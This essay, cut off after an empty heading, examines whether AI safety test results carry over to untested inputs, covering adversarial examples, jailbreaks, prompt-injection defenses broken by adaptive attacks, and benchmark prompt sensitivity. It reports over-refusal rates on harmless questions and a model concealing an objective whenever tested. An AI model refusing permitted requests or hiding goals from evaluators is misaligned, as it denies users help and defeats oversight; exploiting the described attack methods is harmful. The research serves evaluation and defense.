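# Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the assumption that AI models behave alike on similar inputs

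## Carrying test results over to untested inputs

A behavioral evaluation judges an AI model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without examining the model's internals. The tester assembles a finite set of prompts, samples one or more answers to each, grades them and reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Developers and regulators rely on that rate when deciding whether a model should be released, although users will enter prompts that nobody tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behavior under other conditions. This inference depends on a regularity assumption, which is any assumption that links behavior on tested inputs to behavior on untested ones, and testers rarely state theirs.

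Two lines of research cast doubt on such assumptions. One concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that typos and swapped synonyms can be enough to change the output of a program that sorts texts into categories. The other concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions research in which simply rephrasing a harmful request got past the safety training.

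### A refusal test

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a behavioral evaluation that tests whether language models refuse questions that only sound dangerous. It includes 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. To keep a model from scoring well by answering everything, the team also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, changing the safe questions as little as possible. Team members read the answers and labelled each one as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

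Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent when given its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent, but they were erratic. The model explained how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft but declined to help a user beat a partner at checkers. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the safe questions.

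The 38 percent applies only to the 250 sentences tested, but readers take it to describe the model and expect it to refuse a similar share of the harmless but alarming questions that users will think up. Current reporting practice invites the same reading. Anthropic, for instance, reports how often its model Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to single harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones.

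Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and a helpful reply on the next. Röttger and colleagues switched the randomness off. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) instead sampled eight answers to the Python question from Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model that has not yet had chat training, and an automated judge found no refusals among them. (The same paper reports that adding a short cue to the text can induce a refusal of the same harmless question.) The chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows a given behavior is called the elicitation probability, and eight answers give only a rough estimate of it. Many evaluations sample just one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) objects that this sorts prompts into those that elicit harm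 and those that do not, when each prompt really has its own probability of eliciting it.

### Why a clean result needs a linking assumption

If a model passes every prompt in a test, nothing follows from that alone about prompts outside the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows why with two cases. In the first, a manufacturer tests a self-driving car on a dataset with very few snowy roads, and a customer who lives where it always snows buys the car. In the second, a developer evaluates a language model on a benchmark that contains almost no abusive language, but some of the eventual users write almost entirely in abusive language. In both cases, the product can pass its test and still fail much of the time for these people.

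The argument behind these cases is short. Call the inputs on which a model misbehaves its failure region. Let ε be the share of test prompts that fall in the region and δ the share of deployment prompts that do. Now compare two models. One behaves well everywhere. The other gives exactly the same answers outside the region and misbehaves inside it. A test of *m* randomly drawn prompts misses the region altogether with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, and whenever that happens the two models leave identical records. No analysis of identical records can tell the models apart, so any estimate of deployment risk has to be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the expected error, for whichever model the estimate serves worse, is at least

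(δ*L* / 4) · (1 − ε)^*m*

where *L* is the gap in average harm between inputs inside the region and inputs outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose one test prompt in a thousand falls in the region, half of deployment prompts do, and *L* is 1. A test of 200 prompts then misses the region about 82 percent of the time, and the expected error is at least 0.10 when the two models' true risks differ by 0.5. More testing can solve this problem, since 2,996 random prompts will hit the region at least once with 95 percent probability. But if the test distribution excludes the region, ε is zero, the second factor equals 1 for every *m*, and further testing does not reduce the error bound.

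Choosing each prompt based on the answers so far helps only if those answers give some hint about where the failures lie. Srivastava constructs a case in which they give none, using a scrambling function to scatter the failure region so that every new prompt, however the tester picks it, has the same small probability ε of landing inside. Failures in real models are probably less scattered, but a tester who relies on this is already making a regularity assumption.

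This is a worst-case result, and it gives no estimate of how many actual models resemble the bad one. The bad model need not be deceptive, as the snow example shows. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) address deception in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same record as a model without that objective. They limit their objection to claims that some hidden property is absent. They consider behavioral evidence often adequate for narrower claims, such as a bound on demographic bias or robustness to a specified disturbance. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between behavior within the conditions that tests cover, which well-designed tests can put bounds on, and behavior outside those conditions, which they do not measure.

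More data helps with part of the problem. Kaur lists three requirements for a sound inference from test to deployment: a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. A bigger test set meets the first. Sampling from real traffic would meet the second, and would have caught the snow problem, as long as the traffic stayed similar. The third depends most on regularity assumptions, which can be quite bold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the practice of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. This practice assumes that the reply matches what the model does when surrounding software actually puts it in that situation, although the two kinds of input are different. Most of the technical literature starts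 from an assumption that sounds more modest, linking an input only to its close neighbors.

### Smoothness, and what it means for text

Pointwise smoothness is the assumption that every input close to a tested one gets similar behavior. The usual way to make it exact is the Lipschitz condition, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state for inputs made of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. A function *f* satisfies it if there is a constant *K* such that, for all inputs *u* and *v*,

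|*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)| ≤ *K* · *d*(*u*, *v*)

Here *d* measures how far apart the inputs are, and *f* might be the probability that a model refuses. The smallest *K* that works is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If this constant is small, the function is not steep anywhere.

If a model's score can change by at most a known constant *K* per unit of distance between inputs, one test result also applies to nearby inputs. Suppose the model's decision changes when the score crosses a threshold. The margin is the difference between the tested input's score and that threshold. Any input closer to the tested input than the margin divided by *K* must get the same decision. Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply this method to text by measuring distance as the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements. If a text has a margin of 3.5 and *K*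 is 1 per edit, its classification stays the same after any three edits.

For language models, the assumption has to be that behavior changes only a small amount per edit. Continuity is too weak a requirement. A function is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes provided that its input changes little enough, and every function on text meets this definition because two different texts are at least one edit apart. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in output to *K* per edit, but it also excludes no model if *K* can be any number. A refusal probability lies between 0 and 1, so a single edit cannot move it by more than 1, and every model satisfies the condition with *K* = 1. With *K* = 0.01, taking a refusal probability from 0.99 down to 0.49 would require at least fifty edits, so a tester who had checked one prompt would know a good deal about the prompts within a few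 edits of it.

A limit on how much a model's behavior can change per edited character is different from a limit per rewording. A paraphrase can replace nearly every character and keep the meaning, while a few changed characters can reverse it, in which case the model ought to behave differently. Röttger and colleagues built their test from pairs of the second kind, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. A model that treated the two alike would be wrong, so a tight limit across all edits is undesirable. Testers want behavior to stay stable under changes that leave the right answer the same, and identifying those changes takes a judgment about meaning, which counting edits can't replace.

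Several weaker assumptions would still let a tester conclude something from a finite test. One is rate stability, meaning that a behavior's frequency over a fixed kind of input stays about the same, even if single answers flip. Another is tail regularity, meaning that the highest probabilities of eliciting a behavior in a set of prompts grow predictably with the number of prompts. A third is that models share failures, so that an attack found on one often works on another (researchers call this transfer) and weaknesses in one model are informative about the next. A fourth is feature-space regularity, meaning that a model behaves similarly on inputs it represents alike internally, however different they look.

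### The older debate about software

Software engineers argued over the same gap between tested and untested inputs long before they were testing chatbots. *Continuity in Software Systems*, by the computer scientist Dick Hamlet, starts with the example of a lever. As the load grows, the stress inside the lever rises steadily toward its breaking point. An engineer who measures the stress at enough different loads can trust the lever at the loads in between because, as Hamlet writes, "continuity covers the space between samples." A continuous curve can still spike between two measurements, however, and Hamlet adds that something like a Lipschitz condition is necessary. Under such a condition, good behavior at test points a fixed distance apart guarantees good behavior everywhere.

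Programs do not behave continuously by default. Hamlet attributes this to conditional statements, which send a program down one path if some condition holds and down another if it does not. A tiny change in the input can switch the path, and the two paths may have nothing in common. Along any single path a numerical program computes a well-behaved formula, so its output can jump only at the boundaries between paths. A tester can look for jumps there by comparing the outputs on either side, without knowing the right answers. Hamlet also thinks that some programs need to have jumps. Flight control and simulations of natural systems call for continuous behavior, but software is valuable for tasks that no other technology can handle. Hamlet's examples are chess-playing robots, compilers and other programs that process characters, a group that now includes language models.

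The best-known reply came from Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*. They accept that a branch can break continuity, but they show that many everyday programs with branches are continuous. For example, a program that returns *x*/2 when *x* is greater than 2 and −5*x* + 11 otherwise is continuous because both formulas give 1 at *x* = 2. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, from the steeper piece. Chaudhuri and colleagues turned this kind of check into a mostly automatic proof system, which verified the continuity of 11 of the 13 standard algorithms they tried. Sorting is a good example, because changing every number in a list by at most 1 changes every number in the sorted list by at most 1.

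Their examples also show that a program can be continuous in one output but not in another. When the lengths of roads on a map change slightly, the length of the shortest route also changes slightly, but the route itself can switch to an entirely different set of roads. Similarly, a language model's refusal probability could change slightly while its sampled answer flips from yes to no. Chaudhuri and colleagues partly agree with Hamlet, since they say that complete software systems are rarely continuous and aim their method at the parts that are.

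*Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary on their research, offers an explanation for why testing works as well as it does. If a program computes the correct square root of 10, of 100 and of 1,000, people expect it to be right for the numbers in between, although the three results don't guarantee this. The expectation usually holds because programmers "naturally strive toward continuity" and prefer code that they can reason about. This explanation doesn't apply to language models, because nobody writes their behavior line by line. If trained models behave alike on similar inputs, the cause has to be the data, the architecture or the training.

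The most useful evidence from that period partly supports both sides. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) is a rare study that mapped failure regions instead of assuming their shape. It examined two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor and found that all 30 faults studied caused failures across connected regions of the input space, which Bishop called blobs, rather than at isolated points. This helps testers, because a test anywhere near the middle of a blob finds the fault. But the chance of failure also depended heavily on how the inputs changed over time. When each input was independent of the last, the chance of failure stayed constant. When inputs changed in small steps, as they do in a real reactor, the chance of failure fell the longer the program had run without one, because the inputs had usually moved far from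 the blob by then. A long run without failures could therefore mean only that the inputs had stayed in one region. Bishop warned that where normal inputs lie close to a blob, even a small shift in them could change the failure rate very significantly. The programs were simple, and many of the faults were large ones that the developers had caught, so faults that survive into use may be harder to find than these results suggest.

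Hamlet's worry about continuity applies less to neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI models, because they consist largely of smooth arithmetic with few hard branches. The harder problem is that their outputs can still change steeply with small changes in their numerical inputs. Luo and colleagues give the rule that when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole can be as large as the product of the two constants. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each could therefore have a combined constant of about 10^15, which is too large a bound to be a useful guarantee. The true constant for a given network may be far lower, so the steepness of trained models has to be measured.

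### Five views

Researchers who have made such measurements, or built attacks and defenses around them, disagree about what test results show about untested inputs. One group concludes from adversarial examples and jailbreaks that a passed test is weak evidence even about inputs very close to the tested ones. A second group accepts that single answers are fragile but holds that rates are stable, so an evaluation can still estimate how often a behavior occurs over a stated kind of input. A third group focuses on the rare failures that a rate conceals, and argues that these grow along regular curves that testers can extend beyond the prompts they have tried. A fourth group argues that the irregularity is partly an artifact of measuring distance in pixels or characters, and that models look much more regular when distance is measured in their own internal features. A fifth group argues that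 developers can engineer regularity by training models to be smoother, and can in some cases prove a minimum distance that an input must move before the output can change.

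## The view that a passed test says little about nearby inputs

Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and their colleagues have shown, over more than a decade, that a model can pass a test on one input and fail on another that looks the same to a person. They argue that a passed test is weak evidence about nearby inputs whenever somebody is searching for failures. The view began with image classifiers, for which closeness is easy to measure and a short calculation can explain how failures arise.

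### The discovery in image classifiers

In 2013, researchers generally expected that changing a training image too slightly to see would not change the label an image classifier gave it, since the picture would still show the same thing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by taking images that a network classified correctly and searching for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labeled altered pictures of quite different things as ostriches, even though the pictures looked the same as the originals.

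Random changes did far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. One small network for reading handwritten digits made errors on 1.54 percent of its test images. Chosen changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise more than four times as large caused errors on 4.3 percent of images. The network still classified about half of the digits correctly when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read them.

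Other networks also misclassified some of the altered images, so the failures were not just accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split their training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes made for a network from one half caused an error rate of 5.9 percent in a network from the other half. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 per pixel raised the rate to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size.

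Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can amplify a change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. The researchers stressed that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also suggested that failures might be distributed like the rational numbers. There is a fraction arbitrarily close to every number, yet a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost certain not to be a fraction. If failures were like that, every passed test would have a failure right beside it, but random testing would hardly ever find one. Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the paper, soon rejected this idea.

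### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the failures arise because networks are too linear. Their argument starts with the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input coordinate *x*ᵢ by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and decides by whether the total score is above or below zero. If someone adds a small change *η* to the input, the new score is

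*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*

If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the score increases most when every coordinate with a positive weight rises by ε and every one with a negative weight falls by ε, because each change then raises the score. The total increase is ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of coordinates and *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount. The effect on the score therefore grows with *n*, even though ε stays fixed.

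For example, suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, about as many as there are pixels in a small gray image. Each coordinate has a weight of 1 or −1 and changes by 0.01. The worst direction moves the score by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so an attack can lower an image's score from 50 to −50 and give it the wrong label. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical movement is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The probability that random signs would lower the score from 50 to zero is below 10^−540. A tester who tried a million random changes would almost certainly never see the score move by more than 6, and would have no warning that an attack could move it by 100.

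The failing inputs in this example form a connected region. The label flips whenever more than 7,500 of the 10,000 changes push the score down, whichever ones they are. Random signs push it down in about 5,000 places, give or take 50. A vast number of combinations therefore flip the label, but they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible combinations. The faults that Bishop mapped in reactor software also filled connected regions, which made them easier to find. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random tests can miss a failure region even when it is connected and lies right next to a tested input.

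The linear score in the example is continuous, and its Lipschitz constant is 10,000 if the distance between two inputs is the largest change to any one coordinate. The margin is 50, so no change of less than 50/10,000 = 0.005 per coordinate can flip the label. The attack succeeds because its size is 0.01, twice that limit. If the score were 150, the same classifier would resist every attack of that size. Adversarial examples therefore show that a model's margin is small relative to its steepness, not that the model is discontinuous. A tester who knows only that the model passed does not know its margin or its steepness.

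Goodfellow and colleagues tried the same reasoning on trained models. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent errors got 99 percent wrong under attack. A more complex network that classified all ten digits got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. These attacks changed pixels by up to a quarter of their range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. The team also fooled GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, with a change to an image no bigger than the smallest brightness step that a standard image file records.

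They also followed the network's output along a straight line through an image in the direction of the attack. The wrong answers came in long unbroken stretches, which fits the linear account but not the comparison with rational numbers. The linear account also explains why an attack on one network often works on others. Networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights, so the same direction causes errors in all of them. When the digit network and a simple linear classifier both got an attacked image wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time.

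Random noise helped as little in training as it does in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks on images with random noise added, and these networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of attacked images, compared with 17.9 percent for a network trained on attacked images. Noisy images rarely expose the weakness because, as in the example, the average effect of random noise on a linear score is zero.

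Some later evidence counts against the linear account. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slope changes where two regions meet. If the linear account were exactly right, an image and its attacked version would usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

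The finding does rule out exact linearity. It is less damaging to the idea that small effects add up, because a path can cross many regions with nearly equal slopes, and the argument only needs the slope to stay roughly the same along the way. (A rival explanation, which concerns the features that models learn, belongs to the view that models are regular in their own features.)

### Proofs about whole classes of models

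For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that the slope does stay roughly the same. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives the main result. It scales the input to length √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. With random weights of the usual size, it is then very likely that the network's output is at most some constant and that its slope in the steepest direction is at least another constant. If the slope stayed fixed, the distance to the point where the output changes sign would be the output divided by the slope, which is also at most a constant. Relative to the input's length, that is a change on the order of 1/√*d*.

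Most of the proof shows that the slope barely changes over this distance, even though individual units switch on and off. For any fixed input, then, a relative change on the order of 1/√*d* is very likely to flip the sign of the output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this line of results to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

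The theorem covers networks of a fixed depth whose layers do not differ too much in width, and the constants get worse as depth increases. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. A random network whose depth grows fast enough with the size of its input computes nearly the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples but is also useless. They leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linearity of random ones. The theorem does show that adversarial examples can arise without bad data or poor training, since untrained networks of ordinary depth already have them.

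For trained networks, the best evidence on random and chosen changes dates from 2016, when Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a result in *Robustness of classifiers*. A change in a random direction has to be about √*d* times as long as the shortest harmful change before it alters the label, where *d* is the number of coordinates in the input. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the shortest harmful change has a straight-line length of 0.5, and a random one needs a length of around 50, which is √10,000 = 100 times as much. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers, as long as the boundary between one label and another is only slightly curved. For the large photographs that the team used, √*d* is about 400.

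An attacker does not need to be able to change an input in every direction. If only *m* of the *d* directions are available, chosen at random, the smallest change that causes a misclassification grows by a factor of √(*d*/*m*), so an attacker limited to one percent of the directions needs a change ten times as large. The team tested this on trained image networks, with *m* ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of *d*, and the average distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. They also hid a pattern made of faint copies of a few words in a photograph of a flowerpot, and a network then classified the photograph as a pineapple.

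A model can therefore withstand random noise hundreds of times larger than the smallest change that would break it. Fawzi and colleagues present this robustness as good news, which it is for users whose inputs are merely noisy, but it does not make a passed noise test evidence of safety against an attacker. Their measurements closely match their predictions, which suggests that the boundaries of these networks are fairly flat near ordinary images. A tester who knew this could estimate the distance to the nearest failure by dividing the amount of random noise the model withstands by √*d*, but a passed test does not show that the boundaries are flat.

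Another theorem, from 2018, applies to every classifier, including ones that nobody has built. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function generates the images from a list of *d* random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. Smooth here means that the function has some Lipschitz constant *L*. A classifier divides all such lists into regions, one for each label. In many dimensions, most of the lists lie very close to a boundary between regions compared with their own length, which is about √*d*. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of size *η* can push across a boundary is at least

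1 − √(π/2) · e^(−*η*²/2*L*²)

With *η* = 2*L*, the bound is about 83 percent. A typical image, suitably scaled, has a length of about √*d*, so the harmful change is comparatively small whenever *d* is large and *L* is not. The same paper proves a similar result for changes that fool two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share *δ* of the images, and no label comes too close to covering half of them, the share on which a single change fools both is at least the bound minus 2*δ*.

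The theorem offers less support for the worst-case view than the paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of images by changes of at most 10 percent of the image's length. Changes of 0.02 percent, 500 times smaller, were enough to fool one accurate network that the team tested. The theorem therefore does not show that most of that network's fragility is unavoidable. Its assumption about the data may also be wrong. The theorem would apply to human vision too, so if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

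### Twelve defenses for language models

Many researchers responded to adversarial examples by proposing defenses, but testing these defenses had the same problem as testing the models. A defense could stop every known attack and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned for that defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around 13 defenses that leading conferences had recently published. The inventors of these defenses had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not strong enough ones.

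Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models with 12 defenses. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will read, such as an email, so that it acts against its user's wishes. The defenses work in four ways:

- Three add text to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
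- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four use a separate filter model to detect attacks.
- Two run a hidden check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

The team used four kinds of adaptive attack. The first followed the model's gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second used reinforcement learning to train another language model to attack. The third was an automated search in which a language model kept revising its most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 human participants. For each defense, the team chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work and checked by hand that the successes were real.

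The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works, given a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. Nasr and colleagues reached a rate above 90 percent for most of the 12 defenses, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test set. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injections, had a reported rate of 2 percent on a standard test, but the automated search reached 96 percent.

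For seven of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues compared the search with a single fixed attack from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The table gives the success rates for two of the underlying models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
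| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest case. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even without a defense, but the search succeeded on three quarters of the same tasks. A tester who used only the fixed attack could not have distinguished this model from one that resists all prompt injection. Some defenses made a difference, such as Spotlighting with GPT-5 Mini, but the tester could not have seen that either, because the fixed attack's success rate was zero with and without Spotlighting.

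Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed test sets mislead. Developers often use known attacks to build a defense, so a good result may only mean that the defense fits those examples. Real attackers also invent new attacks, which by definition are not in the set. Srivastava's bound implies that adding more known attacks would not make up for the missing ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can never prove a defense robust and can at best try hard to break it and fail.

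The attacks also depend on some regularity in the models. Unlike in Srivastava's worst case, the defended models' outputs helped the attacker locate failures. Against Data Sentinel, one of the defenses with a hidden check, the trained attacker failed almost completely at first. It then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that fully worked. This strategy can work only if inputs close to a partial failure are more likely than others to be failures. The results are therefore evidence against trusting a passed test, but not evidence that language models behave erratically everywhere.

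The results on language models also differ from those on images. Successful attacks on language models were often whole passages of new text, and it is disputed whether such a passage is close to anything in the test set. There is also no calculation for text comparable to the one for linear scores. Text changes in whole words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot make ten thousand invisible adjustments at once. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on language models were still unreliable. For language models, the worst-case view therefore depends on the record of successful attacks rather than on a derivation.

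The team left out defenses in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios an injected instruction could not change the plan and the attack was bound to fail. They note that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Still, the study does not show that every defense fails, since it excluded these. The exclusion also suggests that the most dependable protection comes from how a system is built, which a tester can inspect without relying on a sample of prompts.

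### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, even though real attackers have limits, because they want to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the system's design and has ample resources, so that a defense doesn't look strong merely because the attacker was weak. The team accepts that a defense may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, which rules out a defense that a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break within a day.

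The attackers in the study were persistent, but their resources were far from unlimited, which strengthens the reply. When the search succeeded, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

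The reply does not establish how likely an attack is to succeed in practice. Most individual human attempts failed. Against MELON, for instance, between 0 and 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance and the attempts are independent, 300 of them will produce at least one success with 95 percent probability. Such a defense could be useless or fairly good, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets and what resources each one takes. A study designed to find out whether a defense can fail does not settle this.

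In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much computation attacks require. They point out that security engineers ask whether an attack is feasible with realistic resources, and that a success rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails on the tenth. They counted the arithmetic operations that three kinds of attack used against ten open models. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, they compared versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To succeed on half of the harmful requests, a gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the larger version as against the smaller one. An attack that tries ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

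An attacker can choose the method that needs fewer resources, so the larger model is not 20 times as safe. The template attack took only half an hour to an hour on a single graphics card to run over 200 harmful requests. Extra safety training had mixed effects. In one pair of models, it lowered the success rate of a prompt-rewriting attack from 98 to 75 percent, but the success rate of the gradient attack rose from 36 to 67 percent. These results support both the view of Ehghaghi and colleagues that the resources an attack needs matter and the worst-case view, because resistance to one attack was a poor guide to resistance to another.

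*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in calls to the target model rather than in computation, because each call gives the company that runs the model another chance to notice the attacker and step in. *Fair ASR* (2026) also compares attacks at equal numbers of calls, and finds that both their success rates and their ranking vary substantially with the number allowed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios and found success rates of only 0 to 1 percent when they counted just the attacker's first turn.

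A company that reliably cut off attackers after a few failures could therefore be much safer than the rates above 90 percent suggest, though an attacker with many accounts, or a copy of the model to practice on, would be harder to stop. The cost of breaking a model already varies widely. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of four leading models withstood its attacks, and that it broke each of the other two for under 300 dollars.

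## The view that rates hold even when single answers vary

People who hold this statistical view treat an evaluation like an opinion poll. Some voters may change their minds between polls, but a party's share of the vote stays the same if as many voters switch to it as leave it. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a tester then rewords all 1,000. If the model now refuses 40 of the requests it had answered and answers 40 that it had refused, 80 results have changed, but the model still answers 10 percent of the requests.

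A single answer can change because of randomness in the model's choice of words or because the prompt is worded differently. The randomness affects a rate less as the number of prompts grows. With 1,000 unrelated prompts and a true rate of 10 percent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about one percentage point. More prompts may not reduce the effect of rewording, because a new wording can push many answers in the same direction. Whether rates are stable under rewording therefore has to be tested, and early results were discouraging.

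### Large swings, and how much of them came from scoring

In the best-known early study, Sclar and colleagues varied details of prompts such as spacing, separators and layout. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trivial changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews two more studies from 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9 percent with the worst one. These results directly challenge the statistical view because they concern overall rates rather than single answers.

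Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the variation came from the scoring. Many benchmarks use rigid rules to decide whether an answer is correct. In a multiple-choice test, the software may check which option the model gives the highest probability, rather than use the model's written reply. In other tests, it searches the reply for an exact pattern. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form gets no credit, and a new prompt format can change the form of every answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, relabeling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

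The team tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They scored the replies twice, first with rigid scoring and then by asking another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each reply matched the known correct answer. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when Gemini judged the replies.

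Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. Switching the judge to GPT-4o mini made little difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was already 0.96 without a judge, because the software could recognize different ways of writing the same expression.

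The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. It was 0.90 with the three proprietary models included, probably because large gaps in ability keep models in order even when their scores move a little. A ranking of very unequal models is therefore more reliable than a ranking of models with similar ability.

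### Steady totals with changing items

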